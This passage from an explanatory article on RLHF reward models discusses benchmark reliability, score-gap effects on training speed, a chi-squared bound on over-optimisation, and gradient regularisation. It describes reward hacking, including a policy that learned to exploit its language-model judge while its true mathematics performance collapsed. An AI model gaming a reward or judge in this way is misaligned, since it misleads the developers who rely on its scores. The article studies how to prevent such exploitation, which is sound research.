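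*RewardBench 2* reports a more favourable result, with benchmark scores correlating strongly with the results of best-of-N selection, which the benchmark's format resembles. The scores were less reliable for predicting the results of PPO training, where the match between the reward model and the policy also mattered. A developer can therefore use such a benchmark to rule out weak reward models, but not to choose safely among strong ones.

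*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy training can be extremely slow if the reward model gives a policy's typical responses nearly equal scores, even when it orders all of them correctly. This problem is separate from exploitation. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often. The gradient that makes the better one more likely is a quarter of the score gap, or 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01. Pairwise accuracy is 100% in both cases. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would solve the problem if the gaps were small on every prompt, but not if they were small on only some.

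A less accurate reward model with wider gaps between its scores can train a better policy in the same number of steps. A regularisation penalty that narrows these gaps could therefore slow policy training without changing accuracy. The spread of scores also depends on which responses the policy produces, so a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another.

### Penalising large changes in probability

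No available measure of accuracy rules out exploitation, so developers also restrict the policy. The IBL penalty of Miao and colleagues restricts it in a reward model's latent space. Other methods compare the probabilities of responses before and after optimisation, or use the gradient of the policy's objective.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the learned reward correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which plays the same role as the reference policy. With ρ for this correlation, they prove that

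true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Each gain is the amount by which the new policy raises average reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the density ratio of the new policy to the base policy, averaged over the new policy's responses, minus one.

In the example with A, B and Z, suppose that the true qualities are 2, 1 and 0, while the reward model again scores them at 2, 1 and 6. The correlation between true quality and score is 0.93. For best-of-10, χ² is about 1.1, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.70 standard deviations. The actual gain is 0.96. For best-of-1,000, χ² is about 399, and the theorem guarantees only that true quality will not fall by more than 1.54 standard deviations. It falls by 1.52.

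A low pairwise error cannot replace the assumption about correlation. If Z's true quality is −100 instead of 0, the pairwise error is still 0.002, but the correlation drops to −0.12 and the theorem no longer applies. This happens because correlation depends on how bad Z is, while pairwise error depends only on which response in each pair ranks higher. A developer can't calculate the correlation exactly, because that would require true numerical rewards.

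The theorem suggests maximising the learned reward minus a multiple of √χ², instead of the usual KL penalty. The two penalties differ most for responses that have become much more likely, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio and χ² depends on the ratio itself. For a response that has become 1,000 times as likely, these are 6.9 and 1,000. In the earlier example, where the KL-penalised policy produced Z 84% of the time, the KL divergence was 5.4 and χ² was about 705.

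Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model providing the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 for the base policy to 9.16. With the best setting for each penalty, it rose to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². These are medians of five runs. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs, so the experiment is much better evidence for using a penalty than for choosing χ² over KL. The researchers chose the best settings using the true reward, which a developer couldn't do. They did not train a policy directly on the larger reward model because, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit that model too.

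The general theorem covers agents that take many actions in sequence. For these agents, it applies to the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of the situations an agent encounters and the actions it takes in them. For a chatbot that writes one response to each prompt, this is the same as the distribution of responses. When an agent takes many actions, small changes in each one can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising changes in the actions did not improve on the base policy, while penalising changes in the occupancy measure reduced the base policy's losses by about a third.

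### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Distance penalties also discourage harmless changes to the policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the distance penalty with one on the squared length of the policy's gradient. They argue that exploitation often leads to a sharp peak in the learned reward, where a small change to the response causes a large change in score. Penalising the gradient steers training towards flatter regions. The algorithm estimates the penalty's effect by taking a small trial step along the gradient, recomputing the gradient and comparing the two.

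The theory links sharpness to the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than 0.5, but the reward model scores some similar pairs more than 3 apart. If these misscored pairs make up a tenth of the pairs the policy produces, the bound implies the model's loss is at least 0.02 higher than that of the true reward. A separate result shows that a flat maximum limits how common such pairs can be.

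That result assumes a policy with continuous, normally distributed actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. Both results need a measure of distance between responses, and Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a language model's hidden states might provide one. More importantly, although the argument shows that sharp peaks imply errors, it does not rule out errors in flat regions.

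In their experiments, the gradient's length correlated with the reward's accuracy during training, and gradient regularisation gave a higher win rate than a KL penalty when a GPT model judged the responses. They also trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Although this judge had the correct answers, the policy learned to exploit it, and true performance collapsed as the gradient grew. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse.

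Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether their method keeps a policy out of flat regions where the reward is wrong. A reward model that has learned to prefer apologies could create such a region. If it gives a high score to any response with several apologies, small changes to the wording barely affect the score, and the policy can settle on such responses without reaching a sharp peak in the reward.
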